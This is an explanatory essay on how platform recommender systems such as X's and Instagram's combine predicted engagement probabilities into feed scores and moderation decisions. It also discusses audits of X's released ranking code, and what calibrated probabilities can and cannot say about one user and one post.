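# Explaining the Probabilistic Outputs of Platform Algorithms to Their Users

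## How a platform decides what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or advertisements, for a particular user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) each use one to fill the feed, the scrolling list of items that a user sees on opening the app. For each item it might show, the system estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, watch or report it. These estimates largely determine which items appear and in what order. Platforms also use similar estimates to help decide which advertisements to show a person and which posts to take down.

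Users often ask why a video appeared in their feed, or why their own post reached almost nobody. These questions are hard to answer well because the output is a number about one person that a model calculates from the recorded behaviour of millions of others. Any answer has to start with what the system does between the user opening the app and the first post appearing.

Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies adopted the idea only in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Around 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with EdgeRank, a formula that engineers wrote by hand. It combined an estimate of how much the user wanted to hear from the poster with a weight for the type of item (photos counted for more than text), and it lowered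 an item's score as the item aged. Machine learning later replaced it. A machine-learned model is also a formula, but a training program sets its many internal numbers, adjusting them until the formula's outputs fit a record of past behaviour. Engineers still choose what the model should predict and what to do with the predictions.

Narayanan finds that the large platforms are much more alike than different. They gather candidate items, predict what the user would do with each, combine the predictions into a score, and then filter and mix the scored items, though they also do some filtering earlier.

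### Gathering candidates

A candidate is an item that the system is considering showing to a user. Meta (2023) describes how it fills Explore, the part of Instagram where people discover new posts, from billions of available items. No platform can run its best model on billions of posts while a user waits, so Explore narrows the pool in stages. A quick search picks out thousands of posts, a light model cuts these down, and a heavier, more accurate model evaluates only the best hundred.

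Instagram's main feed starts from a smaller pool, the posts of accounts that the user already follows. According to Meta's description, *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, a light model selects about 700 of these posts and the system then scores about 500. Facebook's feed starts from what Meta calls the "inventory", the new posts and the older posts with new activity that a person could see on opening the app. X draws on both kinds of pool. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) describes a store of recent posts from followed accounts and a separate search through everyone else's posts.

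That search relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, learned from data, that represents a user or an item. The individual entries have no preset meaning. Two neural networks (models built from many simple connected calculations) produce the lists, one for users and one for posts. Training brings a user's list close to the lists of posts that the user is likely to engage with. To compare a user with a post, X's system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In a made-up example with two entries per list, if the user's embedding is (0.8, 0.2), a post with the embedding (0.7, 0.1) scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. A post with the embedding (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.26, so the first post is the better candidate. Real lists are longer. The small model that X released for outsiders to run uses 256 entries.

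The search is fast because the platform can compute the posts' embeddings in advance, but it is less accurate because the two networks work separately. Neither can use information about the user and the post together, such as how often this user has liked this author's posts, which Meta describes as usually the most powerful kind. A post that the search misses never gets a score, even if the user would have enjoyed it.

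Before scoring candidates, X also discards duplicates, posts past a certain age, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from an account or contain a word the user has muted.

### Predicting actions

A model then predicts engagement with the remaining candidates. Engagement means the recorded actions, friendly or hostile, that users take on an item, such as a like, reply, share, watch or report. For each action, the model produces a predicted probability, an estimate between 0 and 1 that a given user will take that action on a given item.

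The list of actions can be long. In May 2026, X named fifteen, including replying, opening a photo, and following or blocking the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about X's code, puts the number at sixty. Instagram's models estimate, for example, whether the user will turn on a video's sound, swipe to the end of a set of photos, or send the post to a friend. Some of their predictions, such as how long the user will spend on the author's profile, are amounts of time rather than probabilities. YouTube also ranks videos mainly by how long it expects the user to watch them.

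A model makes these predictions from features, which are pieces of information such as a post's age or whether the user follows its author. Meta publishes some of the features behind each Instagram prediction. For example, the estimate of how long someone will look at a post uses how much text is laid over the photo and how many times that person has tapped the reshare button in the last 28 days. X has dropped the features that engineers used to design by hand, and its model works from the user's own history of likes, replies and shares.

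The platform trains its model on records of past showings. Each record contains the features at the time someone saw an item and what that person did next. Training adjusts the model until it gives high estimates mostly to showings that ended in the action and low estimates mostly to those that did not. Explore's models take in new data as often as every hour. Narayanan writes that the model in effect learns how similar users have responded to similar posts, and that behaviour matters more to that similarity than age, gender or location because there is so much behavioural data. He roughly calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of the videos leaves a record covering more than half a million videos.

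Platforms use engagement as a stand-in for what they care about, which is revenue and whether people come back. A platform can see at once whether a user liked a post or scrolled past it, but it has no good way to measure how a single post affects revenue or return visits. Engagement can be a poor stand-in, however. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and thumbnails designed to bait clicks, many of them sexualised, spread across the site. The company then switched to expected watch time.

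### Combining the predictions into a score

Fifteen probabilities for each post do not yet put the posts in order. For that the system needs a score, the single number by which it orders candidates:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the actions". The system multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight, which sets how much that action counts. Likes, replies and shares have positive weights. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower. X states the formula in this form in its code. It released more of that code in August 2026, as Bell reported in *X is testing a tool that will let users see...* (2026). Meta uses the same formula for Explore, with a negative term for the chance that the user asks to see less of something. In 2018, Facebook switched its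 feed to a measure called "meaningful social interactions". According to Narayanan's reconstruction, this was also a weighted sum of probabilities, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster.

In an invented example, a user called Maya opens her feed, and the system has to choose between post A and post B for the top place. To keep the arithmetic short, it considers only three actions she might take. The probabilities are made up, but the weights for a like and a report are figures that outside readers have found in X's code.

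| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: product | Post B: probability | Post B: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.0400 | 0.05 | 0.0250 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.012 | 0.0600 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | 0.00005 | −0.0117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0666** | | **0.0733** |

Post B goes first, although Maya is less likely to like it. She is slightly more likely to reply to it, but A still leads on likes and replies together, 0.0900 to 0.0850. B overtakes A because of reports. The model estimates a one in 10,000 chance that Maya will report A and a one in 20,000 chance that she will report B, and this tiny difference lowers A's score relative to B's by more than A's lead.

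The weights multiply forecasts about a single person who has not yet seen the post, not counts of what earlier readers did. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes, even though a report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. Earlier reports affect the score only if they change the forecast. Reports are also so rare that, with an ordinary weight, the risk of one would barely affect the score. At a weight of −5, it would lower post A's score by only 0.0005.

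Maya's other probabilities are somewhat high. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at below 1% on most platforms and at a little over 5% on TikTok.

The score has no unit. If the platform doubled every weight, every score would double and the order would stay the same, so 0.0733 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of Maya's other candidates. A higher score also doesn't increase readership proportionally. In 2023, Twitter's formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. Narayanan argues in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that it would be wrong to infer that those posts reached two to four times as many people, because reach also depends on how users respond and how the system responds to them in turn.

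A company chooses the weights based on the trade-offs it wants, using a good deal of automated search. Explore has hundreds of adjustable settings, including the weights. Meta's engineers choose a measure to raise and limit how far others may fall, and a program then tries combinations of settings on live traffic, sometimes for more than a month. A faster method estimates the effects from old data in hours, but it works only where results on old data closely match results on live users.

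The weights also change. In 2023, Twitter kept them in a file separate from its code because it adjusted them so often. Mick, a user who read the code in December 2026, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. By then the weight for a like was 0.708, and the weight for a report was still −234. The platform can therefore rank the same post differently from one month to the next, even when its predictions are the same.

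### Filtering and mixing

Platforms rarely show posts strictly in order of score. If a user often engages with one author, everything that author posts will score high, and a few prolific accounts could fill the screen. X therefore lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one in the list. Suppose Maya's list already has another post by B's author, and the system multiplies B's score by 0.8 (again an invented figure). B's score drops from 0.0733 to 0.0586, which puts A ahead of B even though no prediction about Maya has changed.

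Instagram also lowers a notification's relevance score if it resembles those the user has already received, by multiplying the score by a factor between zero and one (InfoQ, 2025). Explore can apply blunter rules, such as not showing two posts by the same author in a row.

After choosing the top posts, X runs a last check that removes spam, deleted posts and violent material. It also places advertisements among the posts. Instagram's feed may also contain advertisements and suggested posts that come from systems other than the one that ranks posts from followed accounts. Two neighbouring items on a screen can therefore come from different models.

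### Cut-offs in moderation

Platforms also use predicted probabilities in content moderation, the enforcement of their rules about what people may post. A model estimates the chance that a post breaks a rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and the platform acts when the estimate passes a set cut-off. It may remove the post or demote it, leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. For example, a platform might remove posts above 0.95 and demote those above 0.70, so it would demote a post at 0.71 but not one at 0.69.

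When a platform ranks posts, only the order of the scores matters, so how well a post does depends on what else is available that day. With a cut-off, the platform compares each post's score to a set value, regardless of how other posts score. Somebody has to choose that value, and a lower one catches more posts that break the rule but also more that do not.

Even a small demotion can sharply reduce a post's reach. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network of users, then reduced the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction made almost no difference to its reach, but a 20% reduction cut its reach to about a tenth, because the post no longer spread beyond the poster's immediate circle. His model is simplified and he attaches no importance to the exact figures, but the sudden drop is a reason to take even mild-sounding penalties seriously. Outsiders can learn little about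 the models that trigger these penalties. Twitter left even the training code for most of its rule-violation models out of its 2023 release, fearing that people would use it to evade them.

Feeds, advertising and moderation differ mostly in what the model predicts. A feed model predicts many actions by one user on one item. Advertising systems often aim only for clicks, which are so rare that an ad with a revolting picture can succeed if 0.1% of viewers click on it out of morbid curiosity. The calculation doesn't include the people who recoiled. A moderation model predicts whether the post breaks a rule, which is a question about the post rather than about Maya. These uses can overlap. A platform can also use the estimated probability that a post is hate speech as a feature in ranking, so the post may appear lower in the feed even if that probability is too low to get it removed.

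## Transparency, interpretability and explanation are different things

If a platform published its scoring formula, weights and filtering rules, Maya would know how the system chooses posts in general. She would still not know why it ranked post B above post A, because she would not have the probabilities the model calculated for her. It helps to have separate terms for these two kinds of knowledge.

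Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, whether or not the recipient can understand it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or predict what it will do. An explanation is an answer to a particular person's question about why an output occurred.

Transparency, interpretability and explanation can each exist without the others. If a company published every internal number of its ranking model, it would be fully transparent, but almost nobody would understand the model any better. A short hand-written formula like EdgeRank is easy to understand, but a company can keep it secret. The message "You are seeing this because you follow Ana" explains why a post appeared without disclosing any code, even if nobody at the company understands the model. That explanation may also be false, and the user would have no way to tell.

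A general account of a system also differs from an account of one output. "We add up weighted predictions" applies to every post in every feed, while "B ranked above A because the model predicted it was half as likely to be reported" applies only to two posts in one person's feed on one occasion. A platform can give the general account once to everybody, but it has to produce a new particular account for each question, using data that only it holds.

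Different people need different information. An auditor, meaning a regulator, researcher or journalist who checks a system on the public's behalf, usually asks about a pattern, such as whether paying accounts get more reach. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen who audited X's code, suggest testing this by scoring matched posts with the author's paid status switched on and then off. The results would be of little use to Maya, and a sentence about her feed would not tell the auditor whether the same was true for anyone else. *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2022) likewise treats transparency as a list of separate things that a platform could disclose, so a platform cannot act on a request to "be more transparent" until it knows which of them to disclose.

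### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret. The person looking at it may not know how to read code. Or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, because it combines very many quantities in ways that do not match the steps of human reasoning. Publishing the code addresses the secrecy, and teaching people to read code, or having an expert read it for them, addresses the lack of skill. None of these makes the model simpler, and the company's own engineers face its complexity as much as Maya does.

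Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes several things people mean when they call a model interpretable. They may mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability), that each input and each number in the model has its own meaning (decomposability), or that mathematicians understand how the training procedure behaves. Lipton calls these properties "transparency", a term he does not use to mean disclosure. He separates them from "post-hoc" interpretations, which are produced after training, such as an explanation in plain words or a similar example. A post-hoc interpretation can be useful without showing how the model works, but it can also mislead.

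A platform's scoring formula does well on Lipton's tests, because anyone with a calculator can multiply fifteen probabilities by fifteen weights, and each number stands for something that can be named, such as the chance of a reply. The model that supplies the probabilities fails both tests, because it performs far too many calculations to follow by hand and its embeddings consist of numbers with no preset meaning. Lipton also warns that simple kinds of model are not always easier to understand. A weighted sum over thousands of features is also too large for anyone to grasp.

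A ranking system can have an interpretable last step and an uninterpretable step before it. Much of the argument over X's code is about which of these steps a release covers.

### What X released between 2023 and 2026

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first very large platform to publish its recommendation code in detail. Its owner, Elon Musk, said at the time that any interested person would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Musk was promising interpretability, which publishing code provides only if readers can work out from the code what the system will do.

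The code that Twitter released in 2023 made parts of its ranking system understandable to outsiders. An introductory file gave the weights for different kinds of engagement. As Bekavac and Mayer note, replies had 27 times the weight of likes, or 150 times if the post's author reacted to them. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* gives that last weight as +75, which puts a like at 0.5, and the weight for a report as about −369. The code also showed that paying subscribers got a fourfold boost among their followers and a twofold boost among everyone else. Users had more or less known about this boost, but CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* points out that evidence in the code might matter legally, since regulators could treat a paid boost as advertising. The first proposed change to the public code, made on the day of its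 release, was to reduce the boost.

Twitter's open-source release of its algorithm did not include the trained model. An anonymous programmer quoted in *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion* (Robison, 2023) criticised this omission, calling the release "all hat and no cattle". That is too harsh on the release itself, which revealed the boost given to subscribers, but it is a fair comment on Musk's promise, because nobody could predict a feed without the model.

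X updated this code substantially only twice, in July 2023 and September 2025. The 2025 update added Grok, a large language model (the kind behind chatbots, trained on huge amounts of text), to label posts. In January 2026, X released a rewritten system in a new public code repository, which SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, hosts on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Musk had promised on 10 January to release within seven days all the code that decides which posts and advertisements people see, and to update it monthly.

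The new system ranks posts with a transformer adapted from Grok. Transformers are the type of neural network used in language models. helloai compares the 2023 code to a city that different teams built in layers over a decade, and the new code to one model with a few pipes around it. One model is simpler to describe, but more of each decision now happens inside it. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research considers the Grok-based release "less transparent than one might initially assume" in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. In Burrell's terms, X gave up some secrecy but moved its decisions into a model whose complexity obscures them.

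In May 2026, X added a pipeline that outsiders can run, along with a small trained model. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blog post by someone who read the repository, reports that this model has a few layers and takes up about three gigabytes. X's live model is larger, but X does not say by how much. Researchers can now enter a user's history and some candidate posts and see the small model's predictions, which makes the design easier to study. But nobody outside X can check how often those predictions agree with the live model's.

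The largest release came on 13 August 2026. It made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger and added the parameters that weight the different signals, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reported the next day that the release also included the filters for problematic content. Engineers often call a model's internal numbers "weights" as well, so a headline about X releasing its weights is easy to misread. X released the numbers that multiply the live model's predictions, but not the model's internal numbers.

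X's stated aim had changed by then. In an announcement quoted by Social Media Today, the company said its goal was for users to find out "for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach". That requires explanation rather than prediction, and code alone cannot provide it, so X also began testing a page called "Under the hood", where people can download a file about the labels X has attached to their account and posts. Some of these labels reduce a post's visibility. According to Roboin Blog (2026), the account must be at least a year old and have posted ten or more times in the previous month. The file is more personal than the code, but it contains totals for the month rather than information about any one post. It also doesn't cover other people's posts in Maya's feed.

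### An audit that starts from the finished feed

The parts missing from a release are hard to notice, so finding them takes a methodical audit. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code, and it dealt with news apps. Bekavac and Mayer examined the older of X's repositories as it stood after the September 2025 update, so their results do not describe the system that X published in 2026, though their method would work on it.

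Bekavac and Mayer work backwards through the older repository, which has about 615,000 lines of code. They first list the parts of the system that X has publicly described as live or new. They then start at the code that assembles the finished feed and follow its connections to each listed part, setting aside any code that the live feed never calls. For each remaining part, they trace the information it uses back through its sources until they either find its origin in the repository or reach something outside it. A dead end is a point where running code depends on something that X has not released.

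Excluding unused code mattered because X rebuilt the feed in 2025 but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. Their files refer to 36 settings that no longer exist anywhere in the code, including the 17 weights of the old ranking model and a rule that made it easier for verified authors' posts to reach the feeds of people who didn't follow them. A reader who assumed this code was still running would describe a system that X no longer uses. Disclosure can therefore mislead, and releasing more code, the usual remedy, would make this problem worse.

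Bekavac and Mayer then sort each part into one of four tiers according to how much an outsider can inspect.

A part is fully inspectable if the repository contains both its logic and its numbers. Their example is the formula for an account's reputation, which starts from a raw value *r* that depends on who follows the account and how important those followers are:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(*r*)

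Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the system rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and 100. If *r* is one in a million, the reputation is 130 − 71.98, or 58. The arithmetic is simple, but nobody outside X can do it for a real account because *r* depends on data that X has not released.

A part is parameter-dependent if its logic is visible but X sets its numbers elsewhere. For example, the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the viewer does not follow, but the live system may use a different value from this default.

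The third tier is "interface only". The repository shows that the system makes a request and what kind of answer comes back, but X has not released the service or model that produces the answer. Grok's labels are in this tier. The code fetches them for each post and passes them on, but it does not show how Grok produces them.

The least transparent parts appear in the code only as names. For example, X keeps an internal table of "evergreen" posts, which can reach people's feeds by additional routes. The repository doesn't show who or what adds posts to the table.

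Most decisions pass through several tiers. Bekavac and Mayer trace how X's system decides whether to show a subscriber's reply to someone who does not follow that subscriber. About 35 sources can supply such posts, and settings outside the code determine which sources run. The reply must be less than 48 hours old and new to the viewer, and both rules are fully inspectable. An external model, whose inputs include the author's paid status, then predicts fifteen probabilities, and the system adds them up using weights that the release does not contain. The system multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56.25% of the score if X uses the default values. An outsider can therefore see the age limit and the arithmetic, but not how the model produced the fifteen probabilities, on which the result mostly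 depends.

### The 13 dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in the code that serves the live feed.

| Part of the system | What the release lacks | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 ranking weights | The values in live use | Parameter-dependent |
| Switches for Grok's labels, the alternative ranking model, evergreen posts and logging | Whether each is on | Parameter-dependent |
| Reputation score | The data and settings for calculating it | Parameter-dependent |
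| Main ranking model | The model, its features and its internal numbers | Interface only |
| Alternative ranking model | The model and the definitions of its actions | Interface only |
| Scores for similarity of interests | The services that supply them | Interface only |
| Grok's labels | The model and its instructions | Interface only |
| Grok's topic categories | The identifiers that link scores to topics | Interface only |
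| Index of evergreen videos | How videos get into it | Interface only |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | The full set, including the political ones | Opaque |
| Table of evergreen posts | Who or what fills it | Opaque |
| Gold, grey and older verification badges | How X assigns them | Opaque |
| Video carousel in the feed | The whole product | Opaque |

A published ranking formula may reveal little about how posts are ranked. X's repository lists all thirty ranking weights, but each has a default value of 0.0, so with the published values every post would start with a score of zero. An auditor can see which actions X predicts but not which it rewards, and could inspect little of the ranking steps beyond the multiplication and addition.

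The release is more mixed on filtering. It gives some rules in full, such as the age limit. It also shows that four other filters remove any post Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. But it doesn't define "spam", or the labels "slop" and "low quality" that Grok also applies. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer point to leaked files from Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

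Publishing Grok and its instructions would not entirely solve this. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor who ran Grok again on a post might get a different label from the one X stored and used. The auditor would need the stored label to check a past decision.

Another difficulty is that a feature can exist in the code without affecting what users see. Grok can label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for measurement, and Bekavac and Mayer confirm that no filter or ranking step in the release uses it. They also found code, switched off by default, that records how many posts of each kind each user has been served. Whether X uses those records for anything else depends on services it has not published.

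The subscriber boost is the most telling part of the audit. In 2023, anyone who found the right line of code could read the multipliers for subscribers' posts. By 2025, those multipliers were gone or sat in code that no longer runs, and paid status had become one input to the ranking model, which may use it to raise a subscriber's score, lower it or do nothing. The release openly lists this input, so it is no less transparent on this point, but the boost no longer exists as a separate number, and only tests on the model could recover the effect of paid status. X could therefore disclose as much as before, or more, and still leave the public with less understanding.

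All of this concerns released code. Bekavac and Mayer cannot tell which parts X runs in practice, what values it uses, or how often any filter fires. They see the dead ends as a list of precise requests for researchers to make under European law, which seems the right use for them. Since the audit, a researcher can ask X for particular settings and a particular test instead of asking generally how it treats subscribers.

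### What the August 2026 release settled

The August 2026 release of X's newer system included weights in the public code, the kind of information Bekavac and Mayer had found missing from the older system. These weights let outsiders inspect the last step of ranking almost fully, as long as X keeps the published values current. Mick's reading of later releases suggests that X has done so at least into December.

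Outsiders still cannot inspect the model or much of the moderation. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists as missing the live model's internal numbers, the instructions for the language model that labels posts, the advertising auction and the code that builds each user's history of actions. X also hid several cut-offs by replacing them with 9.99. X may well have withheld some of this to prevent evasion, but outsiders cannot tell whether that explains every omission.

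A reader of X's code can learn much of how its detector for coordinated spam in replies works, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's account of the code in August. The detector skips threads whose original author has fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with a high reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international organisations. A language model reads each remaining thread and picks out suspicious replies. Fixed rules then discard some of its findings, for instance if it flagged only one reply or if the thread's author has already answered the flagged account. If a finding isn't discarded, the system sets the reply's score to zero and attaches a label that can limit the reply's visibility. X withheld the language model's instructions "to reduce gameability", according to a note in the code.

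A user whose reply has vanished can rule out this detector if the thread's author had 400 followers. If the author had 4,000, the detector might have been the cause, but the user can't tell from the code, because the decision depended on instructions that nobody outside X has seen. The exemption for government accounts is useful information for an auditor rather than a user.

This kind of reading is beginning to require less skill. Mick goes through each release with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Bekavac and Mayer used Claude to trace references across files before checking the results themselves. People who cannot program can now get a serviceable answer about what a piece of code does, but they have to trust it. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, the most widely shared summary of the August release came from a Grok bot. The summary covered 370,523 lines, which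 very few people will read themselves.

Nobody outside X can yet confirm that the published code is the code that runs. In July 2026, Musk promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would help an auditor more than another large release of code. Without it, auditors who apply findings about the published code to X's feed must assume that the code matches the live system.

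### One post in Maya's feed

Suppose Maya downloads the whole repository, understands it perfectly and assumes it matches the live system. She wants to know why post B was at the top of her feed this morning.

She can learn which stages B must have passed through and look up the weights for that date. She can also rule out a predicted bookmark as the reason B won, since by Mick's account it now adds nothing to a score. If B came from a stranger, she can tell that it was an original post, because X no longer recommends strangers' replies or reposts in the main feed.

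She cannot get anything the system calculated for her that morning. She does not have the probabilities for B, the list of posts it outranked, or the labels X had attached to any of them. She could try to reproduce the probabilities with the small model X released, but she would be using a different model and a history she had pieced together herself. Some settings may also apply only to her. The older code could assign users to experiments with different values, and it had an option, off by default, to vary the ranking weights at random for each user and each day. Mick found that at least one switch in the 2026 ranking code is still not public. It determines whether a post that X has labelled as fishing for replies loses the points for its predicted replies.

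X could close most of this gap without publishing more code if it kept the numbers behind each feed for a while and showed them to the person concerned. Maya could then redo the sum and see that B had moved ahead because its chance of a report was lower. She would presumably then ask why the model had estimated that chance at one in 20,000 rather than one in 10,000, and whether so small a number reflects anything about her at all.

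## What a predicted probability says about one user and one post

Suppose a model estimates a 5% chance that Maya will like a certain post. She sees the post once and either likes it or doesn't. Neither result shows that the estimate was wrong, because a 5% chance allows for both. Checking whether the model's estimates are accurate requires collecting many of them and counting how often users liked the posts.

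### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives a certain probability happen that often. Suppose the model gave a 5% chance of a like to 10,000 showings of posts. If about 500 of them ended in a like, the model was calibrated at 5%. If 800 did, its 5% estimates were too low. Engineers then repeat the count for showings at 1%, 10% and so on. Outsiders can't do this for X's feed because they don't have the live predictions or a record of what each user did next.

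Calibration matters when a feed scores posts by adding up predictions for different actions. If X's estimates for reports were all double the true probabilities, the scores would be the same as if the estimates were accurate and the weight on reports were −468 instead of −234. Calibration would hardly matter if a feed sorted posts only by the chance of a like, since doubling every estimate would leave the order unchanged.

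A calibrated model can still be of little use. The table gives invented figures for 40,000 showings to people whose histories resemble Maya's, 10,000 for each combination of time and type of post.

| | Photo | Text | Photo and text together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 300 likes (3%) | 100 likes (1%) | 2% |
| Evening | 1,300 likes (13%) | 300 likes (3%) | 8% |
| **Whole day** | 8% | 2% | 5% |

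A model that gave each of these showings a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated, because 2,000 of the 40,000 ended in a like, but it could not rank the posts, because they would all tie.

### One post belongs to many groups

Maya opens her feed in the morning, and one candidate post is a photo. A model that uses only the type of post gives her an 8% chance of liking it. A model that uses only the time of day gives 2%, one that uses both gives 3%, and one that uses neither gives 5%. All four models are calibrated on the records in the table.

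A single event belongs to many groups with different rates, and nothing about the event determines which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Weather forecasts have the same problem. In GBH's *Pop quiz 20 percent chance of rain do you need an umbrella* (2014), the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg explains a 20% chance of rain by imagining a database of 1,000 days with similar conditions, 200 of which were followed by rain. The percentage depends on which days count as similar, and Ellenberg says people have argued for a very long time about what such a number means.

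A common answer, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. In the table, that group is photos shown in the morning, so Maya's chance is 3%. But the platform also knows who posted the photo, what Maya last looked at and more, and each added detail shrinks the group. If only 30 similar showings were on record, one more or one fewer like would change the rate by over three percentage points. The narrowest possible group contains a single showing, of this photo to Maya this morning. Its rate will be either 0 or 1, and the platform learns which only after it has shown her the post.

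Accuracy narrows the choice of model but doesn't always settle it. Here, the model that uses only the type of post and the one that uses only the time of day are equally accurate. Each gives 8% to 20,000 showings, 1,600 of which ended in a like, and 2% to the other 20,000, 400 of which did. Yet for a photo in the morning, one model gives Maya an 8% chance of liking it and the other gives her 2%. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. It also arises between large neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting values, and in that case nobody can trace the disagreement to something as simple as the time of day.

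Engineers can learn from the disagreement if it covers enough cases. They could look up the 10,000 morning photos, find 300 likes, and conclude that 8% and 2% are both wrong for that group. They could not check a prediction about Maya and one photo this way.

### Which estimates the evidence can rule out

Dwork, Kim and colleagues turn this into a formal standard in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) by asking whether anyone could tell the outcomes a model predicts from those that really occur. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives a compact version of the definition.

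Let *x* stand for an individual case, such as Maya and one photo, and let *p*(*x*) be the model's probability for it. The definition supposes that each case also has a true probability, *p\**(*x*), which nobody sees. Someone picks a case at random and produces an outcome for it, either by tossing a coin that lands on "like" with probability *p\**(*x*) or by tossing one that lands on "like" with probability *p*(*x*). A test *d*, called a distinguisher, receives the case and the outcome and answers 1 or 0. The model passes if, for every test in a chosen set,

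|Pr[*d* = 1 with the model's outcomes] − Pr[*d* = 1 with real outcomes]| ≤ ε

where ε is a small permitted gap. In practice the recorded outcomes stand in for the coin with the true probability.

Suppose a test outputs 1 whenever the post is a morning photo and the user likes it. In the real records, this happens in 300 of 40,000 showings, or 0.75%. It would happen in 2% of showings if the outcomes came from the model that uses only the type of post, and in 0.5% if they came from the model that uses only the time of day. If ε is 0.1 percentage points, both models fail the test. The model that uses both the type of post and the time of day passes, although it might fail another test.

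If a model passes every test in the set, those tests cannot refute its probabilities, but the probabilities may still differ from the true ones. Two models can pass the same tests and give Maya different numbers if no test picks out the cases on which they differ. The true probabilities might even all be 0 or 1, with every like settled in advance by facts that no test can use. Dwork and colleagues also define stricter versions, in which the tests have more access to the model, and show that the strictest take a lot of computation to satisfy.

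Even a long personal record is of very little help in estimating how likely a user is to take a rare action. Suppose Maya sees 200 posts a day, or 10,000 in 50 days. If her chance of reporting each one is one in 10,000, there is a 37% probability that she will report none of them. If her chance is one in 20,000, that probability is 61%. Fifty days without a report are therefore compatible with both rates. The model's estimate that she is half as likely to report post B as post A has to come mostly from other people's reports and from what her history has in common with theirs. The estimate describes Maya herself only very loosely, though it can still be a good one.

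### A close call between two posts

Small differences in such estimates can decide the order of a feed. Post B outscored post A by only 0.0067, and it would have ranked lower without a difference of 5 in 100,000 in the predicted chance of a report.

B also ranks first because of its higher chance of a reply. If the system counted only likes and reports, A would score higher, at 0.0166 to B's 0.0133. B needs both its lower chance of a report and its higher chance of a reply to make up for its lower chance of a like, so an explanation that gives only one of these reasons is incomplete.

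Other small changes would have reversed the order or come close to it:

| Change | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0666 | 0.0733 | B |
| A's chance of a reply rises from 1.00% to 1.14% | 0.0736 | 0.0733 | A |
| A's chance of a report falls from 10 to 7 in 100,000 | 0.0736 | 0.0733 | A |
| Engineers find all report estimates 2.5 times too high and correct them | 0.0806 | 0.0803 | A |
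| The weight of a like rises from 0.5 to 0.708, its value in December 2026 | 0.0832 | 0.0837 | B |

Two equally accurate models could easily differ by 0.14 percentage points in their estimates of one person's chance of replying to one post, so another model just as accurate as the one in use might have put A first.

An honest one-line explanation for Maya would be "These two posts were almost tied for you, and small differences in the predicted chances of a reply and a report put this one ahead." She may not find that satisfying, particularly if she wanted a cause rather than a set of odds, but it makes clear that the order means little. Three simpler explanations would be worse. "We thought you would like this" is misleading, because the model gave A the better chance of a like. "You are more likely to reply to this" is true, but A was still ahead on likes and replies together. "You are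 less likely to report this" is also true, but it is the worst of the three, because it suggests that Maya often reports posts and that A is nasty, when the model predicts that she will report neither.

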